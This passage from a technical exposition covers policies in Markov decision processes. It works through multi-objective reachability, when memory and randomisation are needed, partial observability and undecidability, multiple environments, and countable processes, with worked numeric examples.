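Engineers often have several such requirements for the same system. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a server that should answer every request with probability above 0.9 and fail with probability below 0.01. The paper develops certificates that let a separate program check the answer to a question about several requirements at once.

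### The set of achievable pairs

A policy's probabilities of reaching t₁ and t₂ define a point in the plane. The set of all these points is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The agent can achieve any point on a segment by choosing at random between the policies at its endpoints before the run begins, since each probability is then a weighted average of the original two. By Kuhn's theorem, a single policy that can randomise at each step can replace this initial choice.

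If both targets are absorbing, the set is exactly the convex hull of the tables' points, the smallest convex set that contains them all. Suppose some policy's point lay outside the hull. A straight line would then separate it from the hull, so there would be weights w₁ and w₂ for which this policy has a larger value of

w₁ · Pr(reach t₁) + w₂ · Pr(reach t₂)

than any table. But this sum is an expected reward, with w₁ for reaching t₁ and w₂ for reaching t₂. The earlier proof by discounting also works for such rewards, even negative ones, so some table maximises the sum. This contradiction shows that no point lies outside the hull. The corners of the hull are points of tables, so deterministic policies attain them.

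*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with three actions that reach the two targets with probabilities (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). The achievable pairs form a triangle. The two sides that meet at (0.5, 0.5) make up the Pareto curve, where the agent can't raise one probability without lowering the other. Tossing a fair coin between the first two actions gives (0.3, 0.4), which is worse than the third action on both counts. To reach the targets with probabilities of at least 0.55 and 0.25, the agent should toss a fair coin between the first and third actions.

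The paper finds suitable policies by linear programming. The unknowns are the expected numbers of visits v(s, a), which have to satisfy the balance equations that we used to replace the clock with an average. The thresholds are linear in these unknowns too. For the process with "left" and "right", the program is

v(left) + v(right) = 1,

0.9 · v(left) + 0.3 · v(right) ≥ 0.6,

0.1 · v(left) + 0.6 · v(right) ≥ 0.35,

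and its only solution is v(left) = v(right) = 1/2. In general, a solution gives a memoryless policy by the same formula as before. Expected visits can be infinite, so the algorithm first transforms the process to rule this out. For absorbing targets, memoryless randomised policies can thus meet every achievable combination of thresholds, and the algorithm finds one in polynomial time. For other targets, the agent may also have to remember which ones it has visited.

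Listing all the corners would take too long, because the same paper constructs processes with n states and only two targets in which the number of corners grows faster than any polynomial in n. The paper also gives a polynomial-time method for approximating the Pareto curve by a list of achievable pairs. For every achievable pair, some pair on the list is at least as large in both entries after being multiplied by 1 + ε.

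A point between two corners doesn't always require randomisation. In *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives*, Berthon, Katoen and Winkler (2024) describe a game show in which a contestant chooses a pair of dice and can win a bike, a surfboard or both. One deterministic policy wins the bike with probability 1 and the board with probability 1/3, and another does the reverse. Choosing between these policies with a fair coin wins each prize with probability 2/3, but so does the deterministic policy of choosing the second pair of dice and rolling only its green die.

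### Mixing a few deterministic policies

*Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) limits the amount of randomness needed. Suppose each of d quantities has a finite expected value under every policy. Then the agent can match any policy's d expected values exactly by randomly choosing one of at most d + 1 deterministic policies before the run begins. This applies to the probabilities of any d events, including events that don't reduce to reachability.

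A draw from a finite list can reproduce any d of the probabilities of a policy that tosses a coin at every step, though, as we saw earlier, it can't reproduce the policy itself. In the triangle example, the pair (0.4, 0.45) requires all three actions, with weights 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

The deterministic policies in the draw may need memory. In Main and Randour's example, a commuter can cycle to work or try to catch a train during a strike. The commuter wants to arrive within 40 time units with probability above 90%, and in less than 27 on average. No deterministic policy achieves both, but a random draw between "always try the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" does. The second policy needs memory to count the attempts.

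If an expected value can be infinite, choosing at random among finitely many deterministic policies may only get arbitrarily close to the desired values. Main and Randour also show that, when expected values are finite, an agent doesn't need to randomise if it has strict priorities, comparing policies on the second quantity only when they tie on the first. For any randomised policy, some deterministic policy does at least as well by this ordering.

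### Hitting an exact probability

An agent may need randomisation even when only one probability matters, if it must achieve an exact value instead of maximising or minimising that probability. In the retry-or-gamble process, suppose it must reach the goal with probability exactly 0.9. Deterministic policies cannot do this, because they reach the goal with probability 0.6, 0.76, 0.856, 0.9136 and so on, depending on how many times they retry before gambling, or with probability 1 if they never gamble.

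One coin toss at the start solves the problem. Let σ attain the maximum M and τ the minimum m. If the agent follows σ with probability λ and τ otherwise, it reaches the target with probability

λM + (1 − λ)m.

As λ goes from 0 to 1, λM + (1 − λ)m takes every value from m to M. For M = 1, m = 0.6 and a goal of 0.9, λ is 3/4. The agent can also meet this goal without memory by gambling with probability 2/17 at every attempt, since it then gambles at some point with probability 1/4.

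We therefore only need to compute the lowest and highest values to decide whether an exact value is possible. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability (Extended Version)* (2025) uses this idea to construct policies for equalities by randomly combining a policy whose value is high enough with one whose value is low enough.

### Comparing two probabilities

We may also want an agent to reach t₁ and t₂ with equal probability, whatever that probability is. Gerlach and colleagues use one process to prove that requirements with equality can need memory, and another to prove that they can need randomisation.

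In their example where memory is needed, action α leads from s to t₁ and then back to s, while action β leads to t₂, where the run stays. A memoryless agent that picks α with probability p reaches t₁ with probability p. It reaches t₂ with probability 1 if p < 1 and 0 if p = 1, so the two probabilities are never equal. An agent that takes α once and then β reaches both targets with probability 1, without randomising. In their example where randomisation is needed, the agent chooses once between reaching a target and missing it, and must reach it with probability 1/2.

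A small change to the first process makes both memory and randomisation necessary. Now α leads to t₁ with probability 0.6 and to t₂ with probability 0.4, while β leads to t₂ with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a dead state. As before, the run returns from t₁ to s, and it stays in t₂ once it gets there.

| Policy | Probability of reaching t₁ | Probability of reaching t₂ |
|---|---|---|
| β at once | 0 | 0.1 |
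| α once, then β | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| α twice, then β | 0.6 | 0.676 |
| always α | 0.6 | 1 |

Taking α more than twice only makes t₂ more likely, so no deterministic policy makes the probabilities equal. A memoryless agent that picks α with probability p reaches t₁ with probability 0.6p and t₂ with probability (0.1 + 0.3p) / (1 − 0.6p). The second number minus the first is

((0.6p − 0.25)² + 0.0375) / (1 − 0.6p),

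which is always positive. But an agent can take α with probability 5/12 on its first visit to s, and β on any later visit. It then reaches each target with probability 0.25.

Gerlach and colleagues solve such problems by treating the difference between the two probabilities as an expected reward. The agent earns 1 on its first visit to t₁ and loses 1 on its first visit to t₂. Once the state records which targets the run has visited, tables attain the largest and smallest expected reward, and choosing between them with a suitably biased coin gives any value in the range. The two probabilities can be equal exactly when this range contains 0.

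The same range answers questions about all policies. John von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin from a biased one is to toss it twice, use the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. Gerlach and colleagues ask what happens if the bias can change between tosses, with the probability of 0 always between 0.59 and 0.61. They let a policy choose the bias. The worst case is 0.61 for the first toss and 0.59 for the second, which gives 0 with probability

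0.61 · 0.41 / (0.61 · 0.41 + 0.39 · 0.59) ≈ 0.521.

The method is then no longer exactly fair, but the probabilities of the two results never differ by more than about 0.042.

### Why a simpler class can be harder to search

When all policies are allowed, we can decide in polynomial time whether one of them reaches t₁ and t₂ with equal probability. Gerlach and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-complete if we allow only tables, even if both targets are absorbing, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely to exist. The problem is also NP-complete if the two probabilities may come from different tables, or if they may differ by up to a tolerance given in the input.

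The proof starts from the hard problem of deciding whether, given k towns, some one-way roads and a starting town, there is a route that visits every town exactly once. In the corresponding Markov decision process, the agent begins in the starting town with probability 1/2 and otherwise in a separate chain of states. In each town, the agent can stop, which leads to t₁, or take a road, which is fatal with probability 1/2. The chain involves no choices, and its length is chosen so that the total probability of reaching t₂ is 1/2ᵏ.

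An agent that takes n roads before stopping reaches t₁ with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so the probabilities are equal exactly when n = k − 1. If an agent following a table returns to a town, it repeats the same loop until it dies, and never stops. An agent that follows a table and stops after k − 1 roads must therefore visit all k towns, so finding such a table means finding the route.

The task is easier for an agent that has memory or can randomise, because it doesn't have to find a route through all the towns. If two towns have roads in both directions, an agent with memory can go back and forth between them, count to k − 1 and stop. An agent that can randomise can instead mix stopping at once with driving until it dies.

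The full class of policies can achieve every value between a minimum and a maximum, and linear programming finds both. The tables achieve only finitely many values, and there can be exponentially many tables to try. Requiring the unknowns to be whole numbers makes linear programming harder for a similar reason.

Suppose the agent only has to reach t₁ with at least the probability of t₂, both targets are absorbing, and both probabilities are measured from the same starting state. Then a table can meet this requirement whenever any policy can. Some table maximises the probability of reaching t₁ minus that of reaching t₂, and we can find it in polynomial time. If the two probabilities are measured from different starting states, even an inequality can require memory, because the agent's choice of action may have to depend on where it started.

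### Conditional probabilities

The conditional probability of A given B is Pr(A and B) / Pr(B), if Pr(B) is positive. An agent may need memory to maximise a conditional probability. Suppose an agent takes a test and passes with probability 1/2. Whether it passes or fails, it then arrives in the same state, where it can file a report or stay silent. We want to maximise the probability that it passed, given that it files a report.

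An agent without memory reports with some probability p, whatever the result. It passes and reports with probability p/2, so the conditional probability that it passed, given that it reported, is 1/2 for every positive p. An agent that remembers the result can choose to report only when it has passed, which raises the conditional probability to 1, although its chance of passing is still 1/2.

Randomisation is never necessary here. Let v be the maximal probability of A given B, and suppose some policy attains it. No policy can make

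Pr(A and B) − v · Pr(B)

positive, and the optimal policy makes it 0. If we generate that policy's random numbers in advance, the average of this quantity over the resulting deterministic policies is also 0. None of them makes it positive, so almost all of them make it 0. At least one of these gives B a positive probability, and it attains v.

Conditional expected rewards can require more memory, as Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017) show in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal (extended version)*. In their example, a fair coin sends the agent down one of two branches. In the first it earns a fixed reward r and reaches the goal. In the second it can go to the goal at once or work first. Each round of work earns 1 but ends in failure with probability 1/2. We want to maximise the expected reward, given that the agent reaches the goal. If it works for n rounds before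 going to the goal, this is

r + (n − r) / (2ⁿ + 1).

The best choice is n = r + 2, so the agent has to count its rounds. n depends on r even though an agent in the second branch can no longer reach the first.

To see why, let v be the best conditional reward. As with probabilities, reaching the goal with a total of n is worth n − v, and failing is worth 0. Another round of work changes n − v into (n + 1 − v) / 2, because the agent survives with probability 1/2. The agent should therefore stop once n ≥ v + 1. The value v depends on both branches, so a larger r raises v and makes the agent work longer. For r = 0, v is 0.4 and the agent stops after two rounds.

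### Requirements on the distribution over states

Some requirements concern the probability of being in each state at a given time, and not what happens along a run. In a model of drug absorption, for example, a run follows a single molecule, but what we can measure is the concentration of the drug in each part of the body. Akshay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, study how to keep such a distribution concentrated on few states. They measure its spread by the entropy

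H = −Σ p(s) · ln p(s),

where p(s) is the probability of being in s. The entropy is 0 if the state is certain and ln n if n states are equally likely. The aim is to keep the highest entropy at any time as low as possible, not counting an initial warm-up period.

In one example, randomisation lowers the highest entropy reached over time. After action a, the agent is equally likely to be in any of five states at time 1 and is in a single known state at time 2. Action b reverses this order. Always choosing the same action therefore gives a highest entropy of ln 5, or about 1.61. If a fair coin decides between a and b, then at each of these times half the probability is spread over five states and the other half is in a single state, so the entropy is (ln 5)/2 + ln 2, or about 1.50. If many molecules follow this policy independently, about half of them spread out at time 1 and the rest at time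 2.

The earlier averaging argument doesn't apply, because the entropy of a mixture is not the average of the entropies. Mixing the two tables adds ln 2 at each time, but it also keeps their peaks from coinciding.

In another example, a policy with memory keeps the entropy lower than any memoryless policy can. The agent starts in a state where action a moves it to a state u with probability 0.7 and otherwise has no effect. After reaching u, it moves back and forth between u and a state w for ever. Action b keeps the agent in the starting state with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends it to one of two dead ends. Under every memoryless policy, even a randomised one, the entropy reaches at least 0.77 at some time. An agent that alternates between a and b, starting with a, keeps it below 0.73. This agent can enter u only at odd times, and if it entered earlier, it is also in u at those times.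 The probability is therefore never split between u and w, whereas always taking a would split it.

A clock is always enough memory for these objectives. The entropy at time n depends only on the state probabilities at time n, and the Markov policy of Derman and Strauch keeps these the same as under the original policy. Akshay and colleagues show that the policy can use the current distribution instead of a clock. Each distribution identifies the time unless one repeats, in which case the policy can repeat the same cycle of distributions forever.

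Allowing randomisation doesn't make these policies easy to find. Linear programming works for thresholds on probabilities because the acceptable pairs form a convex set, but the distributions with low entropy don't form one. For example, being certainly in x and being certainly in y both have entropy 0, but an equal mixture of the two has entropy ln 2. Akshay and colleagues prove that even approximating the lowest achievable entropy to within a certain fixed error is hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply that randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. This remains true if we allow only memoryless policies.

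## When the policy cannot see the state

An agent can follow a table of one action per state only if it knows which state it is in. The contestant in the Monty Hall problem doesn't know where the car is, and a robot with a poor sensor may not know which corridor it is in. Without this knowledge, an agent may need memory to maximise its probability of reaching even a single target. In some processes, policies can get arbitrarily close to an upper limit on this probability but never reach it, and no algorithm can compute the limit for every process.

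A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has states, actions and a finite set of observations. Taking action a in state s leads to state t and produces observation o with probability P(s, a, t, o). The agent knows these probabilities and how likely each starting state is, but during the run it sees only the observations and its own actions, so a policy can use only past observations and actions. A memoryless policy uses only the latest observation.

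### Two states that look alike

An agent starts in state x or state y with probability 1/2 each, and the two states look the same. Action a reaches the target from x, and action b reaches it from y. The wrong action leads to a crash with probability 0.1 and otherwise changes nothing. The agent notices when it reaches the target or crashes.

If the agent could see the state, it would take the right action and reach the target with probability 1. A memoryless deterministic policy that can't see the state has to use the same action in both states. Always choosing a succeeds from x, but from y the agent repeats the wrong action until it crashes, so it reaches the target with probability 0.5, and always choosing b does no better.

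Now let the agent choose a with probability p at every step. From x, each step reaches the target with probability p and crashes with probability 0.1(1 − p), so the agent succeeds with probability p / (0.1 + 0.9p). From y, we swap p and 1 − p. The overall probability of success is

½ · p / (0.1 + 0.9p) + ½ · (1 − p) / (1 − 0.9p).

Both terms are concave in p, and swapping p and 1 − p doesn't change their sum, so the maximum is at p = 1/2. The best memoryless policy is therefore a fair coin flip, which reaches the target with probability 10/11 (about 0.909).

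With one bit of memory, the agent can try a once and then switch to b. It succeeds with probability

½ · 1 + ½ · 0.9 = 0.95.

No policy does better, because the first attempt is wrong with probability 1/2 whatever the agent does, and a wrong attempt leads to a crash with probability 0.1.

| What the agent can use | Best probability of reaching the target |
|---|---|
| latest observation, no coin | 0.5 |
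| latest observation and a coin | 0.909 |
| one bit of memory | 0.95 |
| the state itself | 1 |

In a fully observed process, randomising never improves on the best table. It helps here only because the agent has no memory. If we toss the coins in advance, the agent follows a fixed sequence of actions. With probability 1/2ᵏ, the sequence starts with exactly k equal actions and then switches. Such a sequence succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.9ᵏ, and averaging over the coin tosses gives 10/11. The best sequences switch after one step, and an agent with one bit of memory can always follow one of them.

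The gap between these classes can be arbitrarily large if rewards replace the target. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan give an example with two states that look the same to the agent. In each state, one action earns R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action loses R and leaves it where it is. The action that earns R is different in each state. An agent that always takes the same action earns R at most once and then loses R at every step. An agent that chooses by flipping a fair coin breaks even on average. An agent that alternates between the actions loses R at most once and then earns R at every step.

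According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Michael Littman showed that finding the best policy is NP-hard even among memoryless policies.

### Beliefs

The agent's belief is the probability distribution over the current state, given everything it has observed and done. If the belief is b and the agent takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′(t) = Σ b(s) · P(s, a, t, o) / (probability of observing o),

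where the sum runs over all states s. The new belief depends only on the old belief, the action and the observation, so we can treat beliefs as the states of a new process. The agent always knows its belief, so this belief process is fully observed. As with the product construction, we have added to the state what the agent needs to remember.

In the example, the agent starts with belief 1/2 in each state. If it tries a and nothing changes, it can't be in x, so it now believes it is in y with probability 1. The best policy is now a table that assigns a to the belief that both states are equally likely and b to the belief that the state is certainly y. This table attains 0.95. The one bit of memory recorded which of these two beliefs the agent had.

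There can also be infinitely many beliefs. Suppose the agent has a third action, "look", which doesn't change the state but gives a hint that names the true state with probability 2/3 and the other one with probability 1/3. Each hint for x doubles the odds of x, and each hint for y halves them. If the agent has seen k more hints for x than for y, its belief in x is

2ᵏ / (2ᵏ + 1).

This is 2/3 for k = 1, 4/5 for k = 2 and 8/9 for k = 3, and each k gives a different belief.

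The agent can now look until the hints for one state outnumber those for the other by k, try the action for that state, and switch to the other action if nothing changes. It succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1 / (2ᵏ + 1), which is about 0.989 for k = 3 and 0.9999 for k = 10. The supremum is 1, but no policy attains it, even though the process has only four states, including the target and the crash. To reach the target, the agent must at some point stop looking and try an action. It has then seen only finitely many hints, so both states are still possible and it might crash.

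Unlike the maximum, the minimal probability of reaching the target can always be attained by a table that assigns one action to each belief. The proof that any locally best choice attains the minimum needs finitely many actions in each state but allows infinitely many states, so it applies to the belief process.

When maximising the probability of reaching the target, finite memory is enough to get arbitrarily close to the supremum. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. For any ε > 0, some policy reaches the target with probability within ε/2 of the supremum. For a large enough k, the probability that this policy reaches the target within k steps is at most ε/2 below the probability that it ever does. An agent that copies the policy for k steps and then acts arbitrarily is therefore within ε of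 the supremum, and it needs only finite memory because it has to distinguish only finitely many histories.

### Why no algorithm can compute the maximum

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can decide, for every partially observed process and every number c, whether some policy reaches the target with probability at least c. This threshold problem is undecidable even for blind processes, in which the agent observes nothing. A deterministic policy for a blind process is a fixed sequence of actions, which we call a plan.

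*Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017) gives a compact proof that starts from a puzzle by Emil Post. We have a finite set of tiles, each with one string of zeros and ones at the top and another at the bottom. The goal is to lay tiles in a row, using each as often as we like, so that the tops and the bottoms spell the same string. For example, suppose tile A has 1 at the top and 11 at the bottom, and tile B has 11 at the top and 1 at the bottom. Laying A and then B spells 111 along both the top and the bottom. Post proved that no algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether such a row exists.

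To turn the puzzle into a process, we first need a way to turn a string into a probability. The process reads the string digit by digit and tosses a fair coin for each digit. At the first heads it stops, and it accepts if the current digit is 1. It therefore accepts a string d₁d₂d₃… with probability

d₁/2 + d₂/4 + d₃/8 + …,

which is the string read as a binary fraction. For 111 this is 7/8.

Now let each action of the agent lay one tile. A hidden coin toss at the start decides which row the process reads. If it reads the top row, it accepts with the probability given by that row's fraction. If it reads the bottom row, it does the opposite, and accepts with 1 minus the fraction. When the agent declares the row finished, the total probability of acceptance is

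p = ½ · top + ½ · (1 − bottom).

This equals 1/2 if and only if the two fractions are equal. A small adjustment makes every string end in 1, so that equal fractions come from equal strings.

The last step turns the condition p = 1/2, where p is the probability that the process accepts, into a threshold on the probability of reaching the target. We run two independent copies of the process on the same tiles, and the agent reaches the target if the first copy accepts and the second doesn't. This happens with probability p(1 − p), which is 1/4 for p = 1/2 and less for any other p. Laying only tile A gives p = 3/8 and a success probability of 15/64, just below the threshold. Laying A and then B gives exactly 1/4. An algorithm that could decide whether some plan succeeds with probability at least 1/4 would solve Post's puzzle. Allowing randomised policies doesn't change this, because for every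 randomised policy some plan does at least as well.

Anne Condon and Richard Lipton showed in 1989 that no algorithm can even approximate the maximum, so the difficulty is not limited to borderline cases. Fijalkow's proof magnifies small differences in probability. Take a blind process in which each plan succeeds with some probability p. Whether any plan has p greater than 1/2 is also undecidable. We build a larger process in which a fair coin sends the run to the left or to the right, and the agent then carries out the same plan n times. After the n attempts, a run on the left reaches the target if every attempt succeeded, and a run on the right ends without reaching it if every attempt failed. All other runs go back to the start for another round.

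If the agent repeats such rounds for ever, it reaches the target with probability

pⁿ / (pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ).

For p = 0.6 and n = 10, this is about 0.983, and it tends to 1 as n grows. If no plan has p above 1/2, a run is never more likely to be on the left than on the right, so the agent succeeds with probability at most 1/2. The supremum of the success probability is therefore either 1 or at most 1/2, and no algorithm can always decide which.

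As Fijalkow notes, the 1/2 in this result can be replaced with any number between 0 and 1. An algorithm that outputs 1/2 for every process is off by at most 1/2, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller fixed error.

We can still compute lower bounds on the supremum. For every n, we can compute the best probability of reaching the target within n steps. This probability tends to the supremum as n grows, but in general we can't tell how close it is. Similarly, we can calculate how well an agent can do with 10 memory values, or with 1,000, but there is no computable formula for how many are enough to come within, say, 0.01 of the supremum. Such a formula would give us an algorithm for approximating the supremum, and no such algorithm exists in general.

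### What stays decidable

The problem is undecidable because the agent has unlimited time and late successes count in full. With a fixed number of steps, there are finitely many histories, and we can in principle examine them all. With discounting, rewards after a large number of steps hardly matter, so ignoring them causes only a small error. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) extends both results to processes whose transition probabilities are uncertain. With a fixed number of steps, it is decidable whether the agent can guarantee a given expected reward, and for discounted rewards we can approximate the best guarantee to any precision.

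In this setting too, the minimal probability of reaching a target is easier to approximate than the maximal one. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2020) shows that we can approximate the minimal probability to any precision in every partially observed process. If the target is the set of unsafe states, we can therefore approximate an agent's highest probability of staying safe for ever.

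We can also decide whether some policy reaches the target with probability exactly 1. The answer depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely they are, so we can replace each belief by its set of possible states. With n states there are at most 2ⁿ − 1 such sets. But it is undecidable whether the supremum over policies is 1. In a fully observed process the two questions have the same answer, because some policy attains the supremum. In the example with hints, the supremum is 1 but no policy attains it.

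The second question becomes decidable for policies with a small memory, and is then NP-complete (*Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, 2024).

Another approach restricts how the agent can lose information. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies processes in which the agent, with probability 1, learns the exact state infinitely often, for instance because the system resets from time to time and the agent notices. Without this condition, it can be undecidable whether an agent can, with probability 1, visit a set only finitely often. Under a strong version of the condition, it is decidable whether an agent can satisfy a given parity condition with probability 1, and tracking the set of possible states is enough to decide it.

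Fijalkow and colleagues instead require that the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. The number of states the agent could be in then never grows, so an agent that knows the state never loses track of it. For these processes, their algorithm approximates the maximal probability of reaching the target to any precision. It runs in triply exponential time, and it is not known whether a faster algorithm exists.

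The algorithm uses end components whose members are sets of possible states. In the example with hints, an agent that only looks stays in such a component forever, and x and y both remain possible. If the hints are more likely to be right than wrong, the agent can become as sure of the state as it likes. The supremum is then the average of the values it would have if it knew the state, which is ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1. If each hint is equally likely to name either state, looking never changes the belief. The algorithm then considers only the ways of leaving the component, and the value is 0.95. A search that only increases the number of steps it considers would never settle the value from above, because the agent may still be looking after any number of steps.

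### An environment the agent does not know

An agent may see the state perfectly and still not know how the process behaves. In *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, Raskin and Sankur (2014) consider a medical treatment that has to work for two groups of patients who respond differently, when doctors can't tell which group a patient belongs to. A multiple-environment process has one set of states and several possible sets of transition probabilities, called environments. One environment applies throughout the run, so we can think of it as a hidden part of the state that never changes.

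The look-alike states x and y fit this description. We can replace them with one visible state and two environments, where a is the right action in one environment and b in the other. If each environment has probability 1/2, the problem is unchanged. The state, the action and the observation determine the next state, so the new algorithm applies, as it does to every multiple-environment process whose environments have known probabilities.

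Raskin and Sankur don't assume such probabilities, and ask for a policy that does well in every environment. The policy must meet several requirements at once, so even an agent with unlimited memory may need to randomise. Trying a first succeeds with probability 1 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, and trying b first does the reverse, so a deterministic policy can guarantee only 0.9. If the agent tosses a coin to choose its first attempt and then switches, it succeeds with probability 0.95 in both. No policy can guarantee more, because every policy's average over the two environments is at most 0.95. For this reason, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues object in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) to treating these processes as a special case of partially observed ones, where deterministic policies are always good enough.

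The best trade-off between environments can also require infinite memory. The following process is a version of Raskin and Sankur's example with specific numbers. At each step, one of three things happens, and the agent can't influence which:

| Event | Probability in environment 1 | Probability in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the run returns to s directly | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| the run returns to s by a detour | 0.3 | 0.6 |
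| the run moves on to u | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In u the agent must name the environment, and it reaches the target if it is right. Each direct return doubles the odds of environment 1 and each detour halves them. The agent should therefore name environment 1 if it has seen more direct returns and environment 2 if it has seen more detours, and toss a coin if the numbers are equal. It is then right with probability about 0.783 in both environments, and no policy can do better in one without doing worse in the other.

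To follow this policy, the agent has to know which event leads, and the lead can grow arbitrarily large before the run moves on to u. An agent with finitely many memory values must give the same answer after some histories that favour environment 1 and some that favour environment 2. Each of these histories has positive probability, so the agent is right less often than the policy, though the difference can be small. An agent that counts leads only up to 2 needs five memory values in s and is right with probability 0.750. If it counts up to 5, it needs 11 values and is right with probability 0.782.

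Raskin and Sankur prove that finite memory can approximate every achievable combination of probabilities. They also bound the memory an agent needs to reach probability 1 − ε in both of two environments, provided it can get arbitrarily close to 1 in both. The bound is proportional to log(1/ε) / η², where η is the smallest positive difference between corresponding transition probabilities in the two environments. It grows as η shrinks because the environments become harder to tell apart.

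Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues illustrate two kinds of learning with a pack of cards. In the first game, one card is missing from a pack of 52. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it likes before naming the missing card. With probability 1, it eventually sees 51 different cards and can then name the remaining one. In the second game, the pack has an extra copy of one card, which the player has to name. It can name the card it has seen most often, and more looks make this guess more reliable, but never certain. The supremum of the winning probability is 1 in both games, but a policy attains it only in the first.

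For multiple-environment processes, deciding whether the supremum is 1 is PSPACE-complete, but takes polynomial time if the number of environments is fixed. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues prove this for parity conditions, which include reachability. They also give an algorithm that approximates the best guarantee in double exponential space. Both problems are undecidable for partially observed processes in general. They are decidable here because the unknown environment stays fixed, so the agent can learn about it without tracking hidden changes.

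### Components with separate information

Each component of a system may see only part of the state. Giro and D'Argenio, in *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited*, describe a man who tosses a coin and hides the result, and another who has to guess it. The state of the whole system includes both the coin and the guess. A policy that depends on the whole state can therefore always match the guess to the coin, so the guess is right with probability 1. But the guesser can't see the coin, and is right with probability 1/2 whatever he does.

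Standard verification programs maximise over all policies for the whole system, and so report a maximum of 1. Giro and D'Argenio propose to allow only distributed policies, which consist of one local policy for each component, based only on what that component has seen. Since every distributed policy is also a policy for the whole system, the usual maximum is a valid upper bound on the distributed maximum, though sometimes a loose one. If the guesser has to guess ten coins, the usual maximum is still 1, but the distributed maximum is 1/1,024. Similarly, the usual minimum is a valid lower bound. For one coin it is 0, because a policy that sees the coin can also make every guess wrong.

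If the usual maximum probability of an error is below 0.01, the probability is below 0.01 under every distributed policy too. If the usual maximum is above 0.01, the probability may still be below 0.01 under every distributed policy, because the policies that push it higher may use information that no component has.

No algorithm can compute the exact distributed maximum in general. Giro and D'Argenio prove this by building any blind process from two components, one that chooses the actions without seeing the state and one that sees everything but only carries out the random transitions. A distributed policy for this system is therefore a policy for the blind process, so an algorithm for the distributed maximum would also solve the blind problem. For the same reason, no algorithm can approximate the distributed maximum within a given error or decide whether it is below a threshold such as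 0.01.

The proof must also cover components that choose at random, because the undecidability result for blind processes concerns fixed plans. Giro and D'Argenio show that random choices don't raise the distributed maximum. The averaging argument for a single agent also applies here. For any limit on the number of steps, we can replace the components' random choices with fixed ones, one at a time, without lowering the probability of reaching the target, and each component still uses only what it can see.

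## Infinite models and opponents, where the optimum may not be attained

In a finite process, some table attains the maximal probability of reaching the target. With infinitely many actions or states, there may be no best policy, even if the agent sees everything. There may also be no best policy with finitely many states and actions if an opponent makes some of the choices.

Suppose a state has infinitely many actions, numbered 1, 2, 3, …, and action i reaches the target with probability 1 − 1/i and otherwise leads to a dead state. The supremum is 1, but no policy attains it, because every action can fail and so can every random choice among them. The agent can still get as close to 1 as it likes by choosing a large enough i. For example, action 100 succeeds with probability 0.99. We call a policy ε-optimal if its probability is within ε of the extremal probability.

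### Leave now or go on

We can spread the same choices over infinitely many states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, so that each state has only two actions. In sᵢ the agent can either go on to sᵢ₊₁ or leave, which reaches the target with probability 1 − 1/i and otherwise leads to a dead state. The supremum is 1 from every sᵢ, but again no policy attains it, since the agent can reach the target only by leaving, which always risks the dead state. Going on is the only value-preserving action, but an agent that always goes on never reaches the target.

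The proof for the maximum in finite models fails here because leaving sᵢ loses 1/i, so there is no smallest positive loss. Deleting the actions that lose value cuts every state off from the target.

A later step of the proof can fail too, even if an optimal policy exists. Suppose that in sᵢ the agent can either walk, which leads to the target for certain in two steps, or wander, which reaches the target in one step with probability 1/2ⁱ⁺¹ and otherwise leads to sᵢ₊₁. Both actions preserve the value of 1. An agent that follows the rule "take the shortest path" always wanders, because wandering can succeed in a single step. Starting from s₁, it succeeds with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/8 at the second and so on. It therefore misses the target with probability about 0.578, like the policy with the same probabilities in the loop-or-go process. In a finite process the chance of success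 within N steps has a positive lower bound, so the agent eventually succeeds, but here the chance shrinks too fast to guarantee this.

The proof by discounting fails because there are infinitely many tables. In the leave-or-go-on process, the best table for discount factor β leaves at sᵢ when i² is at least 1/(1 − β), so it first leaves at s₄ for β = 0.9 and at s₃₂ for β = 0.999. The best table keeps changing as β tends to 1, so no single table is best for values of β arbitrarily close to 1.

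### What survives in countable processes

In a countable process, one whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, tables still come within any ε > 0 of the supremum of the probability of reaching the target. For a single starting state, this follows from the finite theorem. Some policy σ reaches the target with probability within ε/2 of the supremum. This probability is a sum over countably many histories, so finitely many of them account for all but ε/2 of it. We keep only the states and actions in these histories, and send the agent to a dead state whenever it would use any others. In the resulting finite process, σ is still within ε of the original supremum, so by the finite theorem some table is too. That table does at least as well in the original process, where the agent may still reach the target after leaving the finite part.

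This argument may give a different table for each starting state. Ornstein proved that a single table can be ε-optimal from every state. In the leave-or-go-on process with ε = 0.01, one such table prescribes going on in s₁ to s₉₉ and leaving in all later states. By the Ornstein result mentioned earlier, if an optimal policy exists, so does an optimal policy that is memoryless and deterministic.

### Visiting a set infinitely often

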